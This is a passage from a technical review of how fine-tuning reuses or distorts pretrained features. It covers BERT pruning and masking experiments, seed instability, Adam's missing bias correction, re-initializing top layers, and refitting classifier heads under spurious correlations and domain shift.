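| Questions on passages (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Hidden words (pretraining task) | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 42.3 |

The 90% figure for WNLI is meaningless because full BERT does no better on that task than always guessing the most common label. The QQP result is meaningful, and a tenth of BERT's weights were enough for that task.

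The controls show that both which weights are kept and their pretrained values matter. But Chen and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on a random network, since they used pretrained BERT to choose the positions of the kept weights. They do note that earlier searches had found no matching subnetworks in large Transformers with random starting weights.

Every score in the table was measured after fine-tuning, which could change all the remaining weights. The experiment therefore shows that a fraction of pretrained BERT is a good enough starting point for learning the task.

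The transfer results are also evidence against BERT having a separate part for each task. Chen and colleagues pruned 70% of the weights using one task and fine-tuned the remaining subnetwork on another. The subnetwork from the hidden-words task did as well on every target task as the subnetwork pruned using that task. Subnetworks from other tasks rarely did. The MNLI subnetwork transferred fully to four tasks, the SQuAD subnetwork to three and the MRPC subnetwork to one. With a loss of up to 2.5 points allowed, however, seven of the eleven subnetworks transferred to at least half of the other tasks.

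At 70% pruning, even some target tasks' own subnetworks did worse than full BERT, which qualifies the success of the hidden-words subnetwork. When Chen and colleagues pruned only as far as each target task allowed, the hidden-words subnetwork matched full BERT on five of ten tasks and came within half a point on three more.

### Fine-tuning the parts judged least important

If one part of pretrained BERT already does a task, the other parts should do much worse at it, even after fine-tuning. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They used Michel and colleagues' importance score for attention heads and extended it to BERT's feed-forward blocks. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads and blocks from a fine-tuned BERT for as long as it kept 90% of its performance on the task. They called the remaining parts the "good"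 subnetwork and built a "bad" one of the same size from the parts they had removed. Finally, they reset both to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them.

Most good subnetworks contained more than half of BERT, so the bad ones had to include some of the same parts. A second comparison reduces this overlap. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the pruning five times with different random starting weights for the new classifier. They kept only the parts that survived every time, usually 10–26% of the network, and compared them with an equally small set of the parts least likely to survive.

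| Task | Full BERT | Large good | Large bad | Size of large bad, random weights | Small good | Small bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

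On MNLI, the least useful parts scored 0.77 after fine-tuning and the most useful parts scored 0.76. The idea that the surviving parts hold the ability to do MNLI cannot explain this. Before retraining, the small good subnetwork scored 0.34 even with its fine-tuned weights, about the same as always guessing one label. Good performance after pruning and retraining therefore does not show which part did the task in the original network.

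Prasanna and colleagues report that the small bad subnetworks did nearly as well as the good ones on six of nine tasks. Three of these, MRPC, RTE and WNLI, provide little evidence, because all the small subnetworks scored close to what they would get by always guessing the same answer. The other three, MNLI, QQP and SST-2, are clear ties. On QNLI, CoLA and STS-B, the good subnetworks did far better, so the choice of subnetwork matters for some tasks.

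The good subnetworks were also unstable. Agreement between the five runs on which attention heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences determined which were pruned. The surviving heads also did not tend to have the attention patterns that could carry linguistic information.

Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the bad subnetworks do well mainly because the tasks are easy. Pretraining still helped, since the large bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, while a randomly initialized BERT of the same size averaged 0.52. The choice of which to keep mattered much more for individual weights than for whole attention heads and blocks. Bad subnetworks made of the smallest weights averaged only 0.51.

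### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) measured the distance between BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned weights were 0.001 to 0.027 from the pretrained ones, on a scale where two unrelated sets of random weights are 0.5 apart, or at a right angle. The largest distance, for MNLI, is an angle of about five degrees.

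Small weight changes are consistent with the reweighting account but do not establish it. Their size depends partly on the length of training, and Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that the distance the weights moved grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Small changes to millions of weights can also add up to a large change in the output. The same caution applies to the sparse weight changes that researchers later found after reinforcement learning in large models.

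The small movements do affect pruning. A weight near zero before fine-tuning usually stays near zero, so magnitude pruning mostly selects weights that were already large. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, instead kept the weights that fine-tuning moves away from zero. Each weight W accumulates the score

S = −Σ (∂L/∂W) · W

over the training steps. A weight that grows from 0.02 to 0.07 gets a positive score, and one that shrinks from 0.50 to 0.45 gets a negative one. Magnitude pruning would keep the second weight, while movement pruning prefers the first.

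With only 3% of the weights in BERT's layers left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 on SQuAD and movement pruning scored 76.3. A version of movement pruning that keeps every weight whose score is above a fixed threshold, rather than a set share of the weights, reached 79.9, compared with 88.1 for full BERT. On MNLI, magnitude pruning scored 68.9, movement pruning 76.1, the threshold version 79.0, and full BERT 84.5. With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude pruning was better.

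A small subset of weights chosen with the task's data can thus work much better than one chosen by the size of the weights. But Sanh and colleagues trained the weights while selecting them, so the subset may have learned the task during that training rather than already being able to do it.

### Selecting weights without changing them

Learned masks are a more direct test of the reweighting account, because the pretrained weights stay fixed and training only decides which ones to switch off. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, gave every weight in the top ten layers of BERT-base its own trainable number m:

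1. If m is at or above a threshold, keep the weight. Otherwise, treat it as zero.
2. Run the masked network and compute the loss.
3. Work out how the loss would change with the mask, and use that gradient to adjust m.
4. After training, store only the mask, one bit per weight.

Step 3 is an approximation because a small change in m usually doesn't change the mask. The classifier also used a learned mask over fixed random weights, so training changed no ordinary weights.

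| Task | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| CoLA | 59.6 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| RTE | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| QNLI | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Named entities | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Choosing a continuation (SWAG) | 80.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

On all eleven tasks tested, masked BERT scored within 0.7 points of fine-tuned BERT. RoBERTa scored lower with masks than with fine-tuning on every task. The gap was less than two points except on RTE, the smallest dataset, where it was nine.

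Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained similar masks, but trained the classifier in the usual way. When they started with every weight switched on, training switched off 1.3% of the weights for MRPC, and the score was 91.3, slightly above the 90.7 from fine-tuning. For MNLI, training switched off 12.9%, and accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 84.3% from fine-tuning. The weights switched off were much larger than those that magnitude pruning would have removed.

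Of the pruning experiments, these support the reweighting account most strongly, because selection accounted for nearly all of the performance. However, they do not identify one particular part of BERT that does the task, since Zhao and colleagues found that different random starts gave different masks with similar accuracy.

Selection can also create new features. Suppose a unit computes a + b − c. Deleting the weight on c leaves a unit that computes a + b, even if no pretrained unit did. Zhao and colleagues' masks make about 71 million choices to keep or delete a weight and take up about 9 megabytes, so they have ample capacity for learning something new.

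### The same procedure on random weights

Masks, like adapters and trained biases, need a control run on weights without pretrained features. Radiya-Dixit and Wang ran one by shuffling BERT's pretrained weights. The score on MRPC fell from 91.3 to 81.2. A network gets exactly 81.2 by calling every pair of sentences a paraphrase, so the mask trained on shuffled weights had learned nothing useful.

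This supports reuse, but it is the only task with a reported score. Mask training is also sensitive to its settings. Even on the pretrained weights, a learning rate ten times lower reduced the MRPC score to 82.0. A fairer control would also search for the best settings for the shuffled weights, and might need more than the 345 training steps used for MRPC.

Other researchers have found good masks for random networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) reports 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10 without training any weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a subnetwork of a larger random network matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

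Masks can also work on Transformers with random weights. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made each layer by applying a different mask to the same random weights. The network reached 29.45 BLEU on a small translation benchmark, about 85% of a trained Transformer's score, and 98% of that score with fixed pretrained word embeddings. So finding a mask that works does not by itself show that the weights already contained the solution.

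*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) comes closest to the full control. It compares masks on pretrained BERT, on BERT with random layers but pretrained word embeddings, and on a completely random BERT. On pretrained BERT, the masks predicted linguistic labels more accurately than an ordinary one-hidden-layer probe, but on both random versions they were less accurate than the probe. The subnetworks in pretrained BERT were concentrated in particular layers, with those for parts of speech lowest, then grammatical dependencies, then named entities. With random layers, they were spread evenly. This is good evidence that the masks found structure from pretraining, at least for these linguistic properties. The same comparison on Zhao and colleagues' eleven tasks would measure how much of the masked networks' accuracy depends on such structure.

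## Whether BERT's top layers are worth keeping

Pruning removes weights or attention heads from all over BERT. Other researchers discarded whole pretrained layers, starting from the top, and found that BERT often did slightly better without them. They were trying to make fine-tuning more reliable on small datasets, where the same recipe can produce a good model on one run and a useless one on the next. Much of this instability came from the optimizer, so its effects have to be separated from any evidence about the features.

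### The same recipe with different seeds

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, which in fine-tuning include the starting weights of the new head and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. They used separate seeds for the head and the data order and ran every combination, 25 × 25 on each of three small datasets and 15 × 15 on the larger SST-2. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in points.

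| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same starting head, different data orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same data order, different starting heads | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

On the small datasets, some runs scored about the same as always guessing the most common label. Fixing either the head's starting weights or the data order barely narrowed the spread of scores, so the outcome seems to depend mostly on the combination of the two. Some sets of starting weights still did better than others on average. One ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2, although the head has only 2,048 of the network's 340 million weights. The best run on RTE reached 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same network.

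Fine-tuning results still vary with the random seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on QQP to 18.2 on a version of RTE, and correlated only weakly with training set size (−0.25).

### What happens in a failed run

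Researchers had usually blamed BERT's unstable fine-tuning on small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what a network learned before. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* and rejected them.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut larger datasets down to 1,000 examples. The table shows their results over 25 seeds on SciTail, an inference dataset built from science questions.

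| Training examples | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,596 | 3 | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Seventy-one epochs on 1,000 examples take about as many training steps as three epochs on the full dataset. Using fewer examples lowered accuracy, but most of the instability came from training for fewer steps. Mosbach and colleagues found the same on reduced versions of MRPC, CoLA and QNLI. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one of 75 runs failed.

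To test for forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful networks fine-tuned on RTE and measured how well each still predicted hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed networks had become much worse at it and the successful ones slightly worse. Resetting roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers to their pretrained weights was often enough to restore this ability. But the failed networks had not learned RTE either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving both labels equal probability. Catastrophic forgetting normally means that a network loses an old ability while learning a new task, so they conclude that failed optimization caused the forgetting, rather than the reverse.

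They trace the failure to vanishing gradients. In a failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers and close to zero in the lower ones, so training changed the top of the network and left the rest almost unchanged. In a successful run, the gradients also started small but began to grow after about 70 steps. By the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT behaved the same way.

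One remedy keeps all the pretrained layers, restores a missing step in the optimizer, and trains at a low learning rate for 20 epochs instead of three.

| Task | Usual recipe, mean (standard deviation) | 20 epochs with corrected optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The usual recipe looks fairly stable on RTE only because so many runs failed. Its mean accuracy is below the 53% that a network gets by always choosing the more common label. The new recipe also gave steadier results than mixout, which keeps fine-tuned weights near their pretrained values. Even so, networks with almost the same training loss differed in accuracy on new examples.

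### The missing correction in Adam

BERT's designers used a modified version of Adam, a standard optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Both averages start at zero. With the usual settings, at each step m becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new gradient, and v becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the new squared gradient.

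Suppose the first gradient is 1. Then m is 0.1, v is 0.001 and m/√v is 3.16. Standard Adam corrects for the zero start by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. At the first step this gives 1/√1 = 1. BERT's version leaves the correction out, which makes each step too large by a factor of

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

| Step | Size relative to corrected Adam |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 |
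| 23 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 234 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, identified this omission as the main cause of failed runs. In their set-up, three epochs on RTE take about 234 steps. The learning rate rises gradually over the first 23, which limits the early damage. But when the learning rate peaks, the updates are still six times as large as intended, and they stay at least twice as large as intended until training ends. Three epochs on MNLI take about 37,000 steps, nearly all of them after the error has faded.

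Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that the correction greatly reduced the spread of results across 50 seeds on each of the four small datasets they tested. On the full MNLI dataset it made almost no difference (86.9% with the correction and 87.0% without).

Adam's bias correction matters here because it changes the size of the steps. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, trained small language models and image classifiers from scratch and found that the correction works only as a hidden learning-rate schedule. It did not improve the best result when they used a well-chosen explicit schedule. This agrees with Mosbach and colleagues, who report that training BERT for longer at a lower learning rate also makes the results much more stable.

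The failed and successful runs started from the same pretrained weights, and the size and number of the steps largely determined how many runs failed, so these results are not evidence about features. The omission does affect some earlier comparisons, however. According to Zhang and colleagues, Houlsby's adapter experiments and those of Stickland and Murray used the uncorrected optimizer, so their scores on small datasets may partly reflect that omission.

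### Random weights in place of the top layers

Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the top layers were a poor starting point. They gave new random weights to the top one to six of BERT's 24 layers and to the pooler, a small layer between the summary token and the head, then fine-tuned the whole network. They used the corrected optimizer throughout, so the omission cannot explain any difference. For each dataset, they chose how many layers to reset by validation score and averaged the test scores over 20 seeds.

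| Dataset | 3 epochs, all layers pretrained | 3 epochs, top layers random | Longer training, all layers pretrained | Longer training, top layers random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| MRPC, 1,000 examples | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
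| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |

With three epochs of training, re-initialization raised the mean score on every dataset. Across these seven and four other reduced datasets, the average gain was 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 points with longer training. MNLI inflates the first figure. Without it, the gain drops from 2.1 points to about 0.45. Re-initialization therefore still helps after the correction to Adam, but training for enough steps removes about four-fifths of the benefit.

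An independent test in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) found even less benefit from re-initialization. It used the corrected optimizer, trained for five epochs and re-initialized the top five layers. Averaged over ten seeds, re-initialization lowered the score from 71.3 to 70.4 on RTE and from 64.5 to 64.2 on CoLA, and raised it from 89.3 to 89.9 on MRPC. It did make predictions steadier. On RTE, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 13.8% of examples when all layers were pretrained and on 10.0% after re-initialization. Of the four stabilizing methods the paper compared, only re-initialization improved stability on every measure.

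The results resemble those of Kaiming He and colleagues on object detection, where a worse starting point mostly lengthened training. The worse starting point was random weights in their experiments, but at the top of BERT it is the pretrained weights.

Re-initializing the pooler alone helped. Re-initializing more layers helped further, until the gain levelled off or reversed. The best number of layers to re-initialize varied between datasets. The worst runs improved more than the best ones.

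### Whether the top layers are specialized for pretraining

If BERT learns a task at least as well without its top pretrained layers, the task does not need the features in them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these layers are too specialized for the pretraining objective. Yosinski and colleagues had described the last layers of image networks in similar terms. Fine-tuning also changes BERT's top layers more than its other layers.

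Re-initialization may instead help because it makes the network behave like a shallower one that is easier to train. Each BERT layer adds its output to its input, so a new layer with small random weights initially passes its input on with little change. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Tinn, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes re-initialization as one of several ways to reduce vanishing gradients. A control like that of Raghu and colleagues, with random weights on the same scale as the pretrained ones, would help separate the two explanations.

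Tinn and colleagues provide some evidence for specialization, because they varied the pretraining objective. They pretrained BERT-size networks on the same biomedical abstracts in four ways, then fine-tuned them with the corrected optimizer for up to 100 epochs. In the re-initialized versions, they randomized only the top layer.

| Pretraining | Sentence similarity, top layer pretrained | Sentence similarity, top layer random | Question answering, top layer pretrained | Question answering, top layer random |
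|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's two exercises | 93.5 | 94.5 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| Hidden words only, two passages per input | 93.1 | 92.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Hidden words only, one passage per input | 75.5 | 85.0 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| ELECTRA (detecting replaced words) | 80.2 | 88.7 | 77.0 | 74.7 |

Replacing the top layer made a large difference to sentence similarity only for the networks pretrained on single passages or with ELECTRA's objective. The similarity task requires comparing two texts, which pretraining on single passages does not involve, so this result fits the idea that the top layer is adapted to the pretraining task. But the similarity dataset has only 100 labelled examples in total, so a few test examples could change the result.

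On question answering, all four networks did worse with a random top layer, so that layer must have held something useful for the task. But three of the four larger networks that Tinn and colleagues tested improved on question answering after re-initialization. When they removed the top six of PubMedBERT's 12 layers, the model's sentence-similarity score hardly changed (92.3 to 92.1), but its score on BioASQ, a question-answering dataset, fell from 87.6 to 74.0.

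The pretraining objective does not fully determine the effect of re-initializing the top layers either. Zhang and colleagues re-initialized those layers in the larger versions of RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BART, all pretrained on general text. RoBERTa's mean on RTE rose from 78.2 to 83.5 and its standard deviation fell from 12.1 to 1.4, which suggests that the gain came mainly from avoiding bad runs. The other means for these three networks changed by at most a point, and ELECTRA did slightly worse on three of the four tasks.

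These results narrow the reuse view but do not contradict it. Much of what BERT transfers is in its lower and middle layers, and the topmost layers help on some tasks and can be removed for others. The experiments do not test the distortion view, because the training and test data came from the same datasets.

### How far down the layers are dispensable

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) re-initialized much more of the network. They kept the first k of BERT-base's 12 layers, for every k from 0 to 12, gave the rest random weights and fine-tuned the whole network. They used 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples for sentiment and question–answer tasks, and 500 and 5,000 for CoLA.

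With plenty of data, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. The middle and later layers usually contributed a larger share when there was less data. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn substitutes for the pretrained middle and later layers if it has enough data, but otherwise depends on them.

This can be reconciled with the finding that re-initialization helps on small datasets, although the two seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues re-initialized at most the top quarter of a 24-layer network and found that extending this too far down hurt performance. Tamkin and colleagues likewise found that re-initializing any single layer had little effect, except for the first layer on CoLA. Both sets of results are consistent with the very top layers being dispensable and the middle layers mattering when data are scarce.

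The most useful layers also differed between tasks. Tamkin and colleagues re-initialized three neighbouring layers at a time before fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. For the question–answer task, almost all the benefit of pre-training came from the first four layers. Performance on sentiment classification fell most when they re-initialized middle layers, and for CoLA the benefit was spread more evenly.

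Diagnostic probes of the first six layers did little better than chance on all three tasks, yet keeping only early layers gave large gains after fine-tuning. A layer can therefore be useful for transfer even if a probe can't read the answer from it, because later layers can learn to build on its output. The probe results matched the benefit of each layer more closely only with 500 examples.

Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled the order of the pretrained layers before fine-tuning. This preserves each layer's weights, including their scale, but changes the order in which the layers process a text. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than randomly initialized ones. BERT's advantage therefore depends on features that the layers build from one another's outputs. It cannot come mainly from well-scaled weights, which accounted for much of the speedup in Raghu and colleagues' medical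 networks.

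## Whether distorted features are lost or only misread

A fine-tuned network that does badly on unfamiliar pictures may have lost the features it needs, or it may still have them but combine them wrongly because its head learned only from familiar pictures. The accuracies that Kumar and colleagues measured fit both explanations. The difference matters because a developer can easily train a new head on a little labelled data, while recovering lost features requires retraining the network.

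### Refitting the head

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers freeze the fine-tuned features, train a new linear head on data that represent the unfamiliar inputs, and measure accuracy on other examples of the same kind. If accuracy recovers, the problem was in the old head. If it doesn't, the information is gone, or at least a linear head can no longer extract it.

Whether a distorted feature is lost or only misread can depend on which data the new head has to fit. In the earlier example, the correct output was x₁ + x₂, and full fine-tuning turned the network's only feature from 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂ into 1.132x₁ + 0.707x₂. A new head of 1.414 gives the right answer for (0, 1) but predicts 1.6 for (1, 0), where the answer is also 1. The best compromise is a head of 1.03, which predicts 0.73 and 1.17. No head fits both inputs any more, as one did before fine-tuning, so this network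 has lost the original feature. If it also had a feature equal to x₁, however, a head with weights 1.41 and −0.60 would restore the correct output. Deep networks have hundreds or thousands of features in their last layer, so a new head has many more features to combine.

Refitting also needs a baseline, because the new head learns from new labels. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies the test to unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget one class of pictures. After four of the unlearning methods, ResNet-18 networks almost never recognized the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but a new head recognized 70% to 83% of its pictures. A network that had never trained on that class reached 45% with a new head, so only accuracy above 45% is evidence that features of the class survived.

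### Misleading backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted the heads of networks that relied on misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. All but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

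Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised this worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training pictures contained no exceptions, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%, so the other networks had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

They then trained new heads on small held-out sets with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table compares these heads with Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. The networks are ResNet-50 for the first two datasets and BERT for the last two.

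| Dataset | Misleading cue | Original head | Refitted head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence inference) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO led by more than a point only on MultiNLI. Refitting lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points because the misleading cues had helped on most examples.

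A new head cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a small network, without pretraining, on pictures that pair an easy digit with a harder image. When the digit always matched the label, the network classified the pictures by the digit alone. A new head could still use the network's features to classify the harder image if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not to tell cars from trucks. When the digit did not match the label in only 1% of the training pictures, a new head could tell cars from trucks too.

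Refitting also had a limited effect on ImageNet networks, which tend to recognize objects by texture rather than shape. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, refitting raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on pictures with altered textures raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, in medical data, refitting can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues.

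### Unfamiliar kinds of picture

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran the test on distribution shifts closer to those that Kumar and colleagues studied. They used Office-Home, PACS, VLCS and DomainNet, four image datasets that are each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and paintings. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all but one domain and froze its features. Then they trained a new head on every domain, including the one they had left out, and tested it on other pictures from the left-out domain.

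The new head improved on the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually did about as well as a network trained end to end on all the domains, but was about five points behind on a few. The features therefore contained most of the information needed for the unfamiliar domain.

As a control, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the same kind of head on the pretrained features without fine-tuning them, and it did not reliably do well. Fine-tuning on the other domains had therefore made the features more useful for the unfamiliar domain.

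They also found direct evidence of misreading. They trained the best head for each domain in VLCS and compared the heads' weights. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for heads that point in the same direction, was only 0.20 to 0.44. They then transformed each domain's features to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. This raised the similarity to between 0.59 and 0.72, so much of the mismatch was a simple change in how the features varied.

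A developer can apply this adjustment without labels from the target domain, but it then recovers much less. On Office-Home, a head trained on adjusted features beat an ordinary one by about three points in each domain, and the gains elsewhere were usually smaller. Most of the 10 to 15 points depended on labelled pictures from the target domain.

### Two different questions

Kumar and colleagues fitted every head on familiar data and asked which method works better when a developer has no labels from the new source. Refitting the head with labeled data from that source measures what the features contain. A network's features can contain everything it needs even if it does badly without those labels, so the success of refitting does not overturn Kumar and colleagues' ranking of the methods. That success is also consistent with their theory of a mismatch between the head and the features.

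To show that fine-tuning destroyed features, researchers would have to train one head on the original features and another on the fine-tuned features, using the same target data. Rosenfeld and colleagues made this comparison, and the fine-tuned features performed better. The result might be the opposite for CLIP, because its more varied pretraining gives it more features that fine-tuning could damage.

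### Distortion that survives refitting

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, measured distortion after refitting the head and still found it. Their network computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + …

Each hidden unit is one feature with a direction w, and the output weights a form the head. In the main experiment, the correct output combines 21 features. The network starts with 20 of them exactly right, as if pretraining had supplied them, and has to learn the last one from 4,000 examples of 500 numbers each.

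After fine-tuning, Boursier and Flammarion refitted the head to the pretraining task, which uses only the 20 old features. Before fine-tuning, a refitted head could do that task perfectly, so any remaining error measures damage to the features themselves. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT damaged the features by similar amounts.

LP-FT only delayed the damage. Its test error was lowest after 160 epochs, before it had learned the new feature. By 5,000 epochs it had learned that feature to some extent, but its predictions were worse because the old features had shifted. Even a shift of about four degrees from the original direction, a cosine similarity of 0.997, hurt performance.

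The problem starts in the probing stage, when the head is trained without the missing feature. The features are never negative, so the old ones can partly make up for the missing one's average output. Suppose there are 20 old features, all at right angles and of equal length, and every correct output weight is 1. With unlimited data, linear probing gives each old feature a weight of about 1.04. These weights must come down as the network learns the new feature, and in ordinary fine-tuning the old features change too. Kumar and colleagues' proof for LP-FT assumes that the pretrained features are already perfect, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

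Training the features more slowly than the head nearly removed the distortion. Boursier and Flammarion used a learning rate of 10⁻² for the head and 10⁻⁵ for the hidden layer, so the head could readjust before the old features moved far. The new unit could still learn because its starting weights were tiny. The head gives such a unit a large output weight, which makes the unit's direction change much faster than the directions of the other units. With this method, the network learned the new feature and predicted far better than with LP-FT, but it needed many more epochs. A penalty on moving the hidden weights also kept distortion low.

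They prove a version of this result for the limiting case where the head learns infinitely faster than the features and the new unit starts infinitely small. The number of examples required grows with the length of the input but not with the number of old features, whereas learning all the features from scratch would require more examples for each additional feature. In the experiment, a randomly initialized network fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a much larger test error, so pretraining in this setting improved generalization as well as training speed.

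This setting is far from a deep image network. The network has one hidden layer and random inputs drawn from the same distribution throughout, and the distortion score measures forgetting of the old task, not accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. With so few units, a refitted head also has little redundancy to draw on, although the results were similar when the network had 80 new units instead of one.

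The tie between LP-FT and full fine-tuning seems to depend on the idealized start. In another experiment, Boursier and Flammarion actually pretrained the network, then gave it a task that needed 10 of the 20 old features and one new feature. Both methods again distorted the features, but LP-FT distorted them less.

### Shortcuts after LP-FT

LP-FT can also fail because the probed head relies on the wrong features. Trivedi and colleagues tested this with pictures that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, but in training the digit usually matches the label too, so the network can use the digit as a shortcut. They then tested the networks on STL photographs joined to random digits. The columns show how often the digit matched the label in training.

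| Method | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

The pretrained features were good enough for about 78% accuracy, but full fine-tuning made the network depend on the digit instead. LP-FT avoided most of the resulting drop in accuracy. Changing the features helped when 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern, and hurt slightly when 1% or none did. Because the heads were trained on the misleading pairs, these scores do not show whether the fine-tuned networks still had the features for recognizing photographs.

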